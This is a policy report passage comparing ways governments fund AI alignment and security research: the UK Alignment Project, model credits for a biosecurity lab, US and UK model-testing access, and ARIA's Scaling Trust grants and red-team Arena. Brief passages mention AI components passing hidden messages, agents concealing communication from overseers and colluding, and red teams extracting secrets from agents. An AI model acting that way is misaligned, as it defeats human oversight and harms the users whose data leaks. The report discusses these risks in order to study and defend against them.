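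Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. A guaranteed order was apparently enough for Pfizer, a large company with its own cash. Moderna might not have managed without push funding, because it would have had to raise the money for a 30,000-person trial and new production lines before knowing whether the vaccine worked. Rocketplane Kistler had failed at a similar stage, with a promising design but too little money to finish it.

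### Conditions behind the results

| | Sematech | NASA cargo | Pneumococcal commitment | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public side needed | Stronger chip manufacturing, later stronger suppliers | Supplies for the space station | Doses for poor countries | A Covid-19 vaccine, quickly |
| How it could tell success | Loosely at first, later by making chips with only American equipment | Safe arrival of cargo at the station | A published standard, including the strains covered | Large trials, with a minimum of 50% effectiveness |
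| Private money at stake | At least half the budget | About $1 billion | Factories and most development costs | Much of Pfizer's costs, little of Moderna's |
| Who judged the work | Members' executives and DARPA | NASA engineers and safety reviewers | Independent experts and the World Health Organization | The US drug regulator |

Sematech had committed partners and capable supervisors but lacked a clear goal, and it paid for a larger factory than it turned out to need. The other three programmes could state what they wanted before they spent most of the money. Partnerships with AI companies and promises to buy AI tools will be harder to run wherever nobody can yet write a test for the result they want.

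A clear test also needs someone competent to apply it. Hackler and Wright report that NASA's safety advisers credited the cargo programme's success partly to its well-qualified technical representatives and its decision to ask companies for the right amount of information, not to fixed payments alone. GAO's *Commercial Launch Vehicles* lists NASA's limited influence over its partners as a disadvantage of the approach.

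NASA's programme has the strongest evidence of additionality, at least for the cargo spacecraft. In 2014 NASA was still the only customer for deliveries to orbit, so companies had little reason to build Dragon or Cygnus without its money and the prospect of its orders. NASA also agreed to advise five other companies without funding them. By 2009 all five had ended their agreements or made little progress, partly because they could not attract investors, according to GAO. The comparison isn't a fair test of the funding's effect, because NASA funded the proposals it thought were best.

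The evidence is weaker for the rockets, which could also launch satellites for other customers. Orbital started developing its rocket in 2007, months before NASA chose the company. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running", which suggests NASA's money sped up its work but was not the only reason for it.

For vaccines, the best evidence also concerns speed and quantity. The main pneumococcal vaccines already existed, and every government wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, so companies would have worked on one without Warp Speed. The effect on Moderna was probably large, but there is no similar company without support to compare it with. Sematech is the only one of these programmes studied with a large comparison group, but has the weakest evidence of additionality. Even a precise estimate of members' research spending would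 not show how much research they would have done without the consortium.

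## Government partnerships with AI companies: the Alignment Project and its American counterparts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pools public and company money in its Alignment Project, as Sematech did, but gives the money to outside researchers as grants. The latent knowledge contest showed that nobody can yet write a test that a solution to the alignment problem would have to pass. AISI therefore pays for work in advance and relies on experts to choose the proposals.

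### £27 million for 60 projects

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, according to the government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*. It started with over £15 million from British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders joined and brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

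OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives no figure for any other partner, so outsiders can't work out how much of the total came from companies, or how much was computing rather than cash.

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications and 59% of the shortlist. AISI therefore rejected most applications at the first stage. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for that stage. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop its full proposal with an AISI research sponsor, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed it.

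Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If AISI awarded the whole £27 million, the average was about £450,000. That average is more than the total the Alignment Research Center paid to the winners of its latent knowledge contest. It can employ a small team to test an idea, while a $20,000 prize can reward someone for proposing a good one. AISI can also offer cloud computing, credits for using companies' models and regular advice from its own alignment researchers, and private funders may invest in commercial ideas.

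AISI has also run smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Asking applicants whether their research depends on the grant is reasonable but proves little, because they all have a reason to say yes. The 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down would provide better evidence. If most of them did their research anyway with other money, the grants probably added little. Howell, Rathje and colleagues used narrow losers in this way to study US Air Force awards. With only 41 teams the result would be rough, and AISI presumably rejected the weaker proposals, but the follow-up would cost very little.

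### What three of the grants pay for

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can tell facts from opinions. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible.

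The readable exchange is useful only if the words contain everything that passes between the two components. LawZero will need to rule out hidden messages like those that caused entries in the latent knowledge contest to fail.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties behave well. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates, and studying what the system should remember. A developer can make a model forget a conversation, which an employer can't do with a human adviser, and this allows rules that would not work among people.

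At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and researchers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether the method works on models of a meaningful size, and whether it can steer training towards solutions that behave as intended. Steering is harder because it also requires a way to recognise those solutions.

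These are descriptions of plans, and the grants are less than a year old. The project's clearest achievement so far is the range of people it has attracted. Established economists and physicists are unlikely to turn to alignment for a small prize, though some may already have been interested in it.

### The second round

In February 2026 the government promised to open a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also said applications were expected to reopen then. The institute later changed the notice on the project's website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It did not give a reason or name a successor.

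One possible explanation is that the money had run out and a second round would have needed new contributions. In February AISI described the £27 million as the total available for alignment research, but according to the later notice, the first round had already awarded over £27 million. AISI has since received more public money, including £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in a package announced in October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). It could spend some of that on alignment grants but has not announced that it will.

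Another possibility is that AISI wants its staff to do other things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that it should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and should not be overstretched. But the extra work would probably be modest. If a sponsor spent half a day a week for four weeks on each of 101 shortlisted proposals, the total would be 202 days, slightly less than one person's working year. Advising 60 projects for half a day a month each would take another 360 days a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so both tasks together would use less than 3% of their time, though the work would fall mainly on its smaller alignment team.

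Uncertainty about future funding rounds may do more harm, because a physicist who moves into alignment on a two-year grant needs to know where the next grant might come from.

### Can funders steer the research?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of system that the grantees study. They might favour research that makes these products easier to sell over research that casts doubt on them. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence which projects AISI chose and would only let AISI support more vetted teams, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

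The dates give this some support. Applications closed in September 2025, and final decisions were due by about 19 November under AISI's timetable, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. The timing argument does not apply to Anthropic or Amazon, which were partners from the start. However, AISI oversaw the selection, and no single partner seems to have paid for most of the project.

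The advisory board has closer ties to the companies and grantees. Its members include Bengio, whose non-profit received a grant, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The government lists another member, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so these ties do not show that a conflict of interest affected a decision. Still, AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled such interests. It could publish each partner's contribution and who stepped aside from which decisions.

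LawZero's grant is weak evidence against company influence, because LawZero is trying to design AI with minimal agency while the companies are competing to sell agents. But it is only one of 60 projects, and funders can influence research before anyone reads a proposal, by helping to decide what the programme is about. AISI asks researchers how to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions presuppose that developers will keep building more powerful systems, which suits the companies. But a government safety institute would probably ask the same questions without any company money, so the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

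The best-known evidence on funder influence comes from medicine, where trials paid for by drug companies report favourable results more often than independent ones. But drug companies often design and run those trials, while the Alignment Project's partners do not design or run the research they fund. A more direct test would be whether a funder contributes again after a grantee's published work embarrasses it.

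An older American programme gave the company less say in which projects were funded. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, each committed $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, such as how to prevent systems from treating some groups of people worse than others. NSF put proposals through its usual peer review, and Amazon took no part in choosing the winners. Awards ranged from $750,000 to $1.25 million. The programme held three rounds of applications and has since closed.

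NSF and Amazon published that they were splitting the funding equally, so anyone could see how much came from Amazon. The choice of topic was more of a concern, because Amazon was the only company funding the programme and was then defending its face-recognition software against findings that the software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Independent peer review can protect the selection of proposals, but funders choose the subject before review begins. The Alignment Project has many partners, which makes it less likely that one company's interests will determine the subject, unless the companies all want the same thing.

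### What £100 million of credits is worth

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced on 24 October 2026, relies much more heavily on in-kind contributions. It will use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit with backing of up to £300 million.

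| Contributor | Headline value | What it will provide |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Research collaboration, and possibly access to models |
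| Basecamp Research | Not stated | Its AI models for biology, and expertise |

A credit lets the lab use a model without paying the usual price. If the company has spare computers, the credit costs it much less than that price, since the main expense is running them. If the company is short of computers, the lab's work displaces paying customers, and the credit costs the company close to the full price. The credit's value to the lab depends on what the lab would have bought with cash instead.

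A government that counts credits at face value could meet a target like the White House's three-to-one ratio without attracting much additional research. Suppose, using invented percentages, that running the models costs a company 30% of what it charges, so a gift of £100 million in credits costs it £30 million. Suppose also that the lab would have spent £20 million of its own money on that company's models, and that it values the other £80 million of credits at a quarter of their price. The gift is then worth £40 million to the lab. If the same held for both companies, their £200 million in credits would be worth £80 million to the lab, and the company contribution for each public pound would fall from an apparent £2 to £0.80.

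Credits can exceed what teams need. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists received $1.05 million in model credits but used only $82,000 worth of language models in the scored final, though they may have used more while preparing. The words "up to" in a pledge of credits therefore matter, because unused credits cost the company nothing.

Credits also can't pay biologists, equip a laboratory or buy a competitor's model, so the £100 million of public money will have to cover most of that. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government has not said over what period it will spend the money. It would provide £20 million a year over five years, or £10 million a year over ten. The announcement also did not name a director, site or start date.

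The access may be worth more to the lab than the credits. Companies filter the information about dangerous biology that ordinary customers can get from their models, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. A laboratory working on defences may need the answers that these filters block, and it cannot get them as an ordinary customer. OpenAI will provide this access through Rosalind Biodefense, an existing scheme for biological defence.

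Donated computing power is more flexible than credits for one company's models. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British cloud companies are to supply the machines and that Nvidia also plans to invest in five start-ups. At the exchange rate that applied to OpenAI's grant, the pledge is worth about £37 million a year at face value, more than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

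A research group with its own computing can train models, alter them and look inside them, while one with model credits can usually only send questions to a finished model and read the answers. Silverstein and Ganguli could not test a new optimiser with credits, because that requires training a model.

The United States tried a broader version of this in the National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF and other federal agencies launched in January 2024. American researchers and teachers can apply for free use of computers, data and models. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Federal agencies supplied their own supercomputers, so researchers did not have to depend on one company's products.

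The pilot was small for the need and was planned to last two years. In 2023 a federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. The centre would manage the resource, but the computing would still have to come from elsewhere.

### American testing agreements

Testing a company's newest model requires access that only the company can give. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI safety institute within NIST, gets this access through agreements with developers. The first agreements, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, covered access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated the earlier two, according to Axios'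 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

| | NSF and Amazon | National AI Research Resource pilot | US testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies provide | $10 million from Amazon | Computing, credits, software and models | Early access to models |
| Who benefits directly | University researchers | American researchers and teachers | Government testers |
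| Who decides on access or awards | NSF | The federal agencies and their reviewers | The company and the government, by agreement |
| Status | Closed | Pilot, with a permanent operations centre planned in 2025 | Five companies signed up by May 2026 |

The agreements are voluntary, but companies have had reason to doubt that their cooperation really is. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The process was not supposed to become a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

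The Trump administration had nonetheless asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already withdrawn its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

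A company that has seen a rival lose access to its market has a strong reason to accept a government's request. This gives American testers more leverage than a memorandum alone would, but it leaves companies uncertain about what they must do and for how long. The planned review covers only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It would exclude models that anyone can download, even though their developers cannot recall them if testers later find a danger.

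### Seventeen days without early access

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so for almost three years its access depended on their goodwill. In September 2026, that access turned out to depend on the US government as well.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request the next day. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. An administration official also said the request was made "because they're American companies".

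Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test these three models either.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

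Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. Seventeen days is less than 5% of a year, but three important models were new at the time. When the government confirmed that testing was under way, the models launched on 22 September had been out for 20 days. Testers could still find flaws for the companies to repair, but they could no longer influence the decision to release.

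If companies refuse access to their closed models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can still test open-weight models, which requires no one's permission. It found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain can use such tests to learn which abilities will soon be widely available, but not to check whether the safeguards on a new closed model work, because each company builds its own.

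A law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. It would not fully solve the problem, because a company that received conflicting instructions from the two governments might delay its British launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do work that depends less on early access, such as setting standards for British testing firms and researching how to verify claims about AI systems.

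The Biosecurity Lab faces the same risk on a larger scale. The government announced it 13 days after the reported reversal, and two-thirds of its headline resources are to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the White House had asked to withhold models. Earlier in the year, the US government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The lab could reduce the risk by building tools that work with more than one company's models, including open-weight ones, and by asking both companies to agree now to replace any blocked access with cash or general computing.

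## British challenge programmes for secure agents and assurance tools

Britain also funds AI security research in ways that do not depend on American companies lending their newest models. The most elaborate example is Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. It combines grants with a contest and focuses on what happens when one person's AI agent has to deal with an agent working for someone else, who may be trying to cheat.

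### What ARIA wants agents to do

The programme's founding document, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), gives the example of a loan applicant who shows a lender their financial history and has to trust the lender to delete it. ARIA would like the two sides' agents to agree on how long the lender may keep the data, and then use cryptography or secure hardware to prove that the lender has deleted it. Similarly, a patient could let a researcher verify one fact in a health record without handing over the record.

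ARIA splits the agent's job into four steps. The agent first turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy, which states precisely what the agent must protect. It then negotiates a shared policy with the other agent. Next, it picks or designs a protocol, a sequence of steps that enforces the shared policy. Finally, it gives its user a report they can check.

ARIA leaves it to others to make agents capable and aligned, and argues that it can make progress on secure interactions even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is partly right, because good cryptography keeps a secret from an agent whether or not the agent is aligned. But cryptography doesn't help a user whose own agent writes the wrong policy at the first step.

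A harder objection is that agents that are good at making private agreements may be difficult to supervise. ARIA itself lists hiding the true nature of their communication from overseers among the new things agents can do, and warns that teaching agents cryptography could help misaligned ones collude against people. It plans a safety committee that would give independent opinions on such risks, which would be useful but weaker than the power to stop a contest.

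### Grants for tools and theory

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has three parts. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) set out the planned grants and prizes in February, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first teams.

| Part | Money | Plan in early 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | £200,000 to £2 million per project | 4 to 6 teams | 7 projects funded |
| Theory | Up to £3 million per project | 3 research centres and 4 to 12 other teams | 2 teams funded |
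| Arena | About £10 million to build and run it, and £8 million in initial prizes | Open by the end of 2026 | Due to open in early 2027 |

One tool project, at the University of Edinburgh, is building a system that reasons about the security of dealings between agents. Another, at the RDI Foundation, is developing agents that audit cryptographic protocols and a benchmark to measure how well they do it. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements to certify the program that controls them.

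One of the theory projects concerns "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof alongside each answer. A user could then rely on the proof without trusting the model. This would solve part of the problem behind the latent knowledge contest, but only for questions that somebody can state formally, which excludes the question of whether a diamond is still in its room.

ARIA has two theory teams, well short of the seven to fifteen it planned. It is still looking for the three research centres through an open call, which it reviews every quarter. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some quarters, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page. The shortfall could mean that ARIA is being selective or that few cryptographers have turned to AI agents so far.

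### Why the grants come before the prizes

ARIA argues that each part of the programme needs the others. Contests are needed because tools that nobody has attacked are unlikely to be secure. But trying out designs in a contest without theory is guesswork, and a single proof that something is impossible can rule out a whole family of designs. Such a proof is a poor target for a prize, since it is the kind of idea Maurer and Scotchmer thought no sponsor could specify in advance.

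Paying for tools early also makes the contest easier to enter. Some of the grants are for basic agents that any team can copy and improve. Without these agents, every entrant would have to pay to build its own, which would favour large companies.

The technology is also immature. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* puts it at about level 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and sets level 7 as the goal. Level 3 is roughly a proof of concept in the laboratory, and level 7 is a prototype that works in realistic surroundings. A team at level 3 would have to pay for years of work before it had much chance of winning a prize.

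Combining grants with prizes means that nobody will be able to say how much each contributed to progress, as with DARPA's 2007 driverless race. Grant holders may also enter the contest with an advantage. ARIA reduces this by making the tools open source by default, so rivals can use the same code.

Because the Arena is delayed, some projects could finish before anyone can attack their work there, unless ARIA extends them. ARIA closed its first call in March 2026, and tool grants last between three months and a year.

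### Small businesses under attack

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* currently describes the Arena as a physical space in Britain where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will act as red teams and earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses.

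This is more ambitious than the design ARIA put to potential builders in March. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) suggested starting with a purely digital contest and adding robots and sensors later. The contest would be made up of sessions in which several agents each received a task and a security policy. For example, an agent might have to buy a machine part without revealing the most its owner would pay. A red team's agent would ignore its own task and try to get the buyer's agent to reveal that figure.

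In March, ARIA planned to launch in October 2026, and the larger design may explain part of the delay. Three organisations are now building the Arena with ARIA: Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses; BT6, a group of AI red-teamers; and Amodo Design, an engineering firm. In March, ARIA planned to reimburse the builder's costs after the work was done and to consider bonuses tied to how many people use the Arena, so the builder would carry little of the financial risk.

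Anyone in the world may enter. ARIA plans to award £250,000 in prizes each quarter, split among the active challenges, and a £1 million grand prize each season. After a trial season, it intends to run four seasons at quarterly intervals. Each would award £1.25 million in prizes, so the initial £8 million would fund about six seasons. At the exchange rate for Nvidia's pledge, a season's prizes would be roughly ten times those in Gray Swan's month-long agent contest of spring 2025.

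That is enough to attract professional attackers, who had little reason to spend months on Gray Swan's contests. Running the Arena will still cost more than the initial prizes, just as running DARPA's 2005 race cost more than its prize.

Teams with more computing power will have an advantage. The founding document promises credits and equipment for smaller teams, but the request to builders rules out guaranteeing fairness between entrants with different budgets. Equal computing power would be very hard to enforce on teams that run agents on their own machines. ARIA could reduce this advantage by ranking agents partly on cost, which it already plans to use as a secondary measure.

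### How to score an agent that is useful and safe

ARIA proposes to give each agent two main scores. Utility measures how well it completes its tasks, and security measures how well it follows its policy. Scoring security alone would favour an agent that never talks to anyone, much as Gray Swan's count of breaks favoured models that refuse everything.

A grand prize needs one winner, so ARIA must combine the scores for tasks completed and policy breaches. Suppose agent A completes 90 tasks out of 100 and breaks its policy 20 times, while agent B completes 60 and breaks its policy once. If each breach cancels out one completed task, A wins by 70 points to 59. If each breach cancels out ten, B wins by 50 points to minus 110. The order changes once a breach cancels out more than about 1.6 tasks. ARIA will therefore have to decide how heavily to penalise a leak, and that decision may affect the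 result more than any entrant's engineering.

Although agents in the new design run real businesses, their profits may not reflect poor security within a single season. ARIA reasons that an insecure agent becomes less useful over a long enough period, but a season may last only three months. A business that leaks its customers' addresses may lose nothing in that time because the customers bear the harm.

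A recent experiment by Andon Labs, one of the Arena's builders, shows another problem with profit as a measure. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to earn the most money in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, despite having no sales, because it spent little on advertising. Same Day Funeral Programs, a business started by another model, found two customers but lost $503.

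Seventy-seven hours is a short time to run a business, and agents may do better over a season. But if the Arena ranked agents by profit and they performed like this, the best strategy would be to stay closed. Red teams would also have little to attack, because an agent without customers handles few payments and holds few secrets. ARIA needs agents to do a minimum amount of trade before their security scores mean much.

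Security scores will also depend on who attacks. An agent may go unbroken because it is robust or because the skilled red teams did not attack it. ARIA plans to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. If it keeps both unchanged between seasons, it can tell whether entrants improved against a fixed opponent, which Gray Swan's contests could not show.

ARIA intends to publish the results, including transcripts, after 60 days by default, with exceptions for dangerous weaknesses. It also asks entrants to release their work after competing. Outsiders could then check far more than they could in Gray Swan's contests. However, published attacks can no longer serve as a held-out test. This matters less than it would in a single contest if ARIA can keep writing good challenges, because it can replace them each quarter.

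DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended with published systems that hardly anyone else could run. ARIA seems to have planned for this problem. It expects to open another funding round in mid-2027 for pilots and for turning the best agents into working products, and it wants to place engineers with organisations that adopt the tools. It is unclear how much money will be left for this, since the Arena's building costs and initial prizes already account for £18 million, or 36% of the budget.

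### The £100 million procurement scheme

The government's Sovereign AI unit, which backs British AI companies, takes a more commercial approach. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first four competitions of a procurement scheme with a budget of £100 million. They cover productivity in the National Health Service (NHS), more efficient computing, AI for defence, and the security of AI agents. The budget is for the scheme's whole life, and the government has not committed all of it to these four competitions (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*).

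The competition on agents, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is the closest to assurance. Sovereign AI asks for a method that an organisation's head of information security could use to decide whether an agent is safe enough for a particular job. Companies may instead propose ways to reduce the risk, such as better monitoring and controls. The unit wants evidence for either kind of proposal and prefers tools that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

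This target is much looser than DARPA's because the challenge specifies no error rate that a tool must achieve and no set of agents to test it on. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the Sovereign AI team, the departments involved and technical experts assess the bids. The US Air Force study of open and conventional awards gives some support for keeping the call loose, but a loose call still needs a strict final test. The National Cyber Security Centre could build a set of agents with known faults, keep it secret, and check whether each company's method identifies the dangerous ones.

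The scheme is for technology that is past early research and ready to be demonstrated. Winners receive contracts to develop, test and pilot it before wider use, so they can be paid before they finish a product. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* puts the smallest contract at £250,000. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) says that some companies can be paid up front, because small firms often lose public contracts for lack of cash reserves or a track record.

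The companies also keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell the results to other customers in Britain or abroad. This gives them a reason to finish the product properly, as ForAllSecure did with Mayhem. But the public could pay twice, once to develop a tool and again to use it. The preference for open-source frameworks may reduce that risk in the agent competition, though it does not oblige a company to give its tool away.

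At this stage the government buys only research and a pilot, although the Treasury describes it as an early customer. A department that likes the pilot must still decide whether to buy and deploy the product, so the scheme is not an advance market commitment.

The government announced the first two winners on 2 December, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that can adapt to difficult front-line conditions. Doubleword received £2 million for an 18-month project to make models cheaper to run, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Neither contract is for agent security. At their average size, the £100 million would pay for about 39 contracts across all fields.

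The case for public money is weaker here than for ARIA's theory grants. Companies that want to use agents already need to know whether the agents are safe, and they can pay to find out. Other public money is available. On the same day as the first awards, Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) reported that the company Conscium would test agents with simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment. With buyers and other funders interested, some of the research would probably happen without the scheme. The scheme may help most by giving small companies access to a demanding first customer, which they cannot easily get by themselves.

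### Money for assurance and the October package

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund focuses more directly on ways of testing AI systems. The government announced it in September 2025 as part of a plan to build a British industry of independent AI assurance firms. The fund is about a fifth the size of Scaling Trust. It could pay for perhaps twenty projects at £500,000 each (an invented figure), so it would have to choose narrow problems to have much effect.

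The government has spent a similar sum on assurance without a contest. A notice on Find a Tender, its website for public contracts, describes a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement, which runs for four years from April 2026. The government awarded the contract directly to one supplier, saying that technical reasons ruled out competition. The centre's duties include sharing knowledge within the assurance industry and among researchers who study how to measure AI.

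A direct award makes some sense for this work because companies can compare their test results only if they measure the same things in the same way. Four years of steady funding suit that better than a series of rival projects. CASP's organisers have played a similar role for protein folding. The disadvantage is that the government has no competing bids against which to judge price or quality.

The Treasury's October 2026 package for AI includes £25 million for a cyber challenge fund and £15 million for an AI challenge prize. The fund could pay for promising proposals, as AISI's own Challenge Fund does, whereas the prize would normally pay for results, unless the organisers hand out much of the money early, as DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge.

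The £15 million is about $20 million, or roughly two-thirds of DARPA's prize money in that contest. It would be enough for a serious competition on one well-defined problem. If it were split among several problems, each prize might be less than the cost of a good attempt.

### What a team has to do to be paid

The British schemes pay at different points in a project, and only a few have reached the stage of paying anyone.

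| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who can use the results | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's tool and theory grants | A promising proposal | Anyone, by default | Nine teams funded, call open |
| ARIA's Arena | A high score or a demonstrated weakness | Anyone, after the contest | Not yet open |
| Sovereign AI contracts | A winning bid based on technology ready to demonstrate | The company, which may sell it | Two contracts awarded, neither for agent security |
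| Centre for AI Measurement | Selection as the only suitable supplier | The assurance industry, through shared knowledge | Contract due to run until March 2030 |

The awards so far show how much has been committed but not whether the projects work. ARIA's teams have not yet faced the attackers the programme is designed around, and Arondite and Doubleword have only just won their contracts. The Arena's first season will provide the first good evidence from any of these schemes on whether public money has made agents harder to cheat.

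Neither ARIA nor the procurement scheme ties payment to a sale. A company that builds a good test for AI agents under a Sovereign AI contract would end up with the rights to it and would perhaps have satisfied one government department. That may be enough for a firm with other customers waiting, but it would be less reassuring to investors in a tool that mainly governments need, such as a defence against a hostile state's agents. Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for the same lack of a guaranteed buyer.

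## Matching the tool to the assurance or security problem

Funders should choose how to pay for work on AI assurance or security according to whether there is a buyer, whether anyone can measure success, whether outsiders can do the work without privileged access to a company's models and computers, and whether they can publish the results without helping attackers. Problems in this field differ so much on these points that no single tool suits them all.

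### Four tests

Measurement matters most for prizes. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Mathematical proofs fit this description, but policy ideas don't, because judging a policy is harder than thinking of one. A sponsor that chooses the wrong criteria will get entries that meet them but achieve little else. An expert panel can use its judgement instead of a formula, but reading entries takes time, and entrants may try to guess what the panel likes.

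Prize money can't help a team that needs access only an AI company can grant. Partnerships are the usual solution, but technology is starting to offer another. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept Gemini's weights hidden from AVERI. Evaluators normally send their prompts to the company's servers, where the company could read them. In this pilot, the two sides relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of what software it is running. The pilot left some things unverified, and AVERI still had to trust Google at some points. If such methods mature, outsiders will be able to compete on problems that now require a partnership.

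Public money adds little if companies would buy a tool anyway. If nobody will ever buy it, a prize may produce a prototype that goes unused. Purchase guarantees suit cases in between, where a buyer wants the product but suppliers doubt it will place an order.

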